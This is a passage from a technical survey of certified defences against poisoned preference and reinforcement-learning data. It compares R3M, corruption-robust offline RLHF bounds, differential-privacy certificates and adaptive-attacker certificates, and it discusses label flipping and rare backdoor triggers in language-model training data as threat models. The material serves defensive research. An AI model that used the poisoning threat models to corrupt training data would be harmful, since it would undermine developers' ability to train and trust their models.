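Bukharin and colleagues tested R3M by combining it with DPO on Llama-2 7B. They had Claude 3 Sonnet compare the tuned model's answers with those of the model before preference tuning. Adding R3M to ordinary DPO raised the win rate from 59.9% to 64.1% on the original HH-RLHF data and from 57.7% to 62.1% on Reddit summaries. These gains are encouraging but not conclusive, because with 800 test prompts each figure has a sampling error of nearly two points. R3M also did better than DPO when the researchers flipped labels at random.

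The test of R3M that came closest to a deliberate attack used simulated robots and flipped the labels on the clearest comparisons. With about 25% of the labels flipped, robots trained with R3M earned between 16% and 26% of the reward they would have earned if trained with the true reward function. Ordinary training gave 8% to 21%, so R3M did better, but neither method worked well.

### Bounds for arbitrary corruption

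In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) allow the attacker to change a share $\varepsilon$ of the $n$ comparisons in any way, including the responses. They first fit a reward model to the $(1-\varepsilon)n$ comparisons that agree with it best, alternating between choosing the comparisons and refitting the model. When the data don't test every feature well, they also build a set of plausible reward models and choose a policy that does well even under the one that gives it the lowest reward.

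How quickly the policy loses reward as $\varepsilon$ grows depends on coverage, meaning how well the comparisons test the features that matter. The last two conditions in the table measure coverage differently, so they aren't directly comparable.

| What the comparisons cover | Growth of the loss | Value at $\varepsilon = 1\%$, without constants |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination of features | Almost $\varepsilon$ | 0.01 |
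| What the best policy needs, measured by the "generalized coverage ratio" | $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ | 0.10 |
| What the best policy needs, measured by the "relative condition number" | $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 0.32 |

When there are many features, the guarantee with the best growth rate holds only if little of the data is corrupted. It requires the corrupted fraction $\varepsilon$ to be at most a fifth of a coverage constant. If each response's feature vector has length at most 1, that constant can't exceed $4/d$, so with $d = 384$ features the limit is about 0.2% of the data.

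The constants matter too. Under the condition that gives $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, the bound for a single-step task is proportional to $d^{3/2}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. With $d = 384$ features, $\varepsilon = 1\%$ corruption and the other constants set to 1, the bound is about 750, which is far more than the largest possible difference in reward between two policies, about 39. The theorem would also need about 200 trillion comparisons.

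These proofs assume that rewards and state transitions are linear in known features. Mandal and colleagues report only preliminary simulations in a grid world and leave language models to future work. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) proves similar growth rates for several agents with different preferences, but its strongest results require intractable computation.

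### Differential privacy: hiding each item's influence in noise

Differential privacy works with ordinary neural networks. At each training update, the developer limits how much any one item can contribute and adds random noise. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* applies this to games, where the protected unit can be one step or a whole trajectory. For preference data, a similar method could treat all of an annotator's comparisons as one protected unit.

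The noise makes the policies worse. The table shows results for DQN. Its last column gives the average number of trajectories an attacker could change without changing an action.

| Game | Noise level | Reward without an attack | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | None | 20.1 | – |
| Freeway | 1 | 16.9 | 32.6 |
| Freeway | 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 |
| Breakout | None | 385.4 | – |
| Breakout | 1 | 366.6 | 3.2 |
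| Breakout | 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 |

COPA, which splits the data, withstood 10.1 changes on Freeway and 6.6 on Breakout in the same tests. At the noise levels where its rewards were closest to COPA's, differential privacy withstood far more changes on Freeway (58.7) and slightly more on Breakout (7.6).

Counted in trajectories, the much larger gap in the guarantees for total reward, 7% of the data against COPA's 0.008%, is probably closer to sevenfold. The Freeway dataset in these tests had 976 trajectories, so 7% is about 70. COPA's 0.008% would be less than one trajectory in that dataset, so it presumably refers to the 121,892 episodes in COPA's original tests, where it is about ten.

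The guarantees for single actions still require training an ensemble, because they come from a vote among 50 noisily trained policies. The reward guarantee can apply to training one policy, but it covers only the average reward across random training runs, so a developer who trains once could get a policy that does worse than the guarantee.

### Attackers who react to each update

All the guarantees so far assume that the attacker finishes before training starts. A company that keeps updating a model on user votes faces attackers who can watch the model change and adjust their attack. In *Certifying Robustness to Adaptive Data Poisoning*, Bose, Udell and colleagues (2024) propose a certificate for this case and apply it to estimating an average. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* extends it to linear classifiers.

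Each new item is bad with probability $\varepsilon$, and the attacker chooses the bad items after seeing the current weights $\theta$. If $\theta'$ denotes the weights after the next update and $\ell$ is the loss the attacker wants to increase, then for any function $f$ the long-run average loss is at most

$$\max_{\theta,\; \text{bad item}} \Big( \mathbb{E}[f(\theta')] + \ell(\theta) - f(\theta) \Big).$$

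This is because the changes in $f$ from one update to the next mostly cancel when added up over time, so their average approaches zero and only the loss remains.

Suppose a system tracks the average of ratings between 0 and 10 by moving its estimate a fraction $\eta$ of the way toward each new rating. Honest ratings average 5, and 1% of ratings are malicious. If we take $\ell(\theta) = \theta$ and $f(\theta) = \theta/\eta$, the terms that depend on $\theta$ cancel, and the bound is $0.99 \times 5 + 0.01 \times 10 = 5.05$. The attacker cannot push the long-run average above this with any strategy, including choosing when the malicious ratings arrive.

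The developer can use the certificate to choose how much regularization or noise to add by minimizing a weighted sum of the clean loss and the certified loss. The inequality holds for any learning algorithm, but finding a useful $f$ and computing the maximum are hard for a neural network. The model can also behave badly for a while without violating the bound, as long as the long-run average stays low.

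### Choosing between these methods and splitting

| Method | Guarantee | Any neural network? | How the tolerated number grows with the dataset | Cost on clean data | Tests on language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting and voting | Same output on one input | Yes | In proportion at a fixed shard size $s$, up to $1/(2s)$ of the data | Less data per member | Yes, up to 4 billion parameters |
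| Trim-K | Policy close to the clean one | No, log-linear only | In proportion | Loses $k$ influential comparisons | Only on frozen text features |
| R3M | Bounded reward error | No, tabular or linear | More slowly than the dataset if the error is to vanish | Small in tests | Yes, 7 billion parameters |
| Mandal and colleagues | Bounded loss of reward | No, linear only | In proportion, up to a limit set by coverage | Discards the worst-fitting comparisons | No |
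| Differential privacy | Bounded average reward, or the same action with high probability | Yes | Grows if each item's share of training shrinks | 5–30% of the reward in the DQN tests | No, games only |
| Adaptive certificates | Bounded long-run loss | In principle, but worked out only for averages and linear classifiers | In proportion | Regularization or noise | Only on fixed text features |

Splitting is the better choice when a single wrong answer matters. A rare trigger is one such case, because a bound on average reward offers little protection against it. Trim-K's bound applies to every prompt, but it would have to be far smaller than in the example above to rule out a harmful answer. Splitting is also better when there are reliable records of who labeled what, because the developer can then count bad annotators instead of bad comparisons.

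If the main problem is careless labeling, R3M is easier to justify. It needs only one model, it has improved a language model in tests, and ordinary mistakes don't require a worst-case guarantee. For a linear scoring layer on frozen features, a developer can calculate most of Trim-K's bound before training and see whether it is small enough to be useful. Differential privacy is worth testing when the concern is a general loss of quality and the developer can accept a weaker model. An adaptive certificate best fits the threat to a system that learns continuously from votes, but for now the developer would have to keep the learned part linear.

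A developer can also use R3M to train each member of a partitioned ensemble. The certificate stays valid as long as each member uses only its own shard and the developer fixes $\lambda$ in advance. If R3M makes the members more accurate despite ordinary labeling errors, they should agree more often, and the larger vote margins would let the ensemble withstand more bad comparisons.
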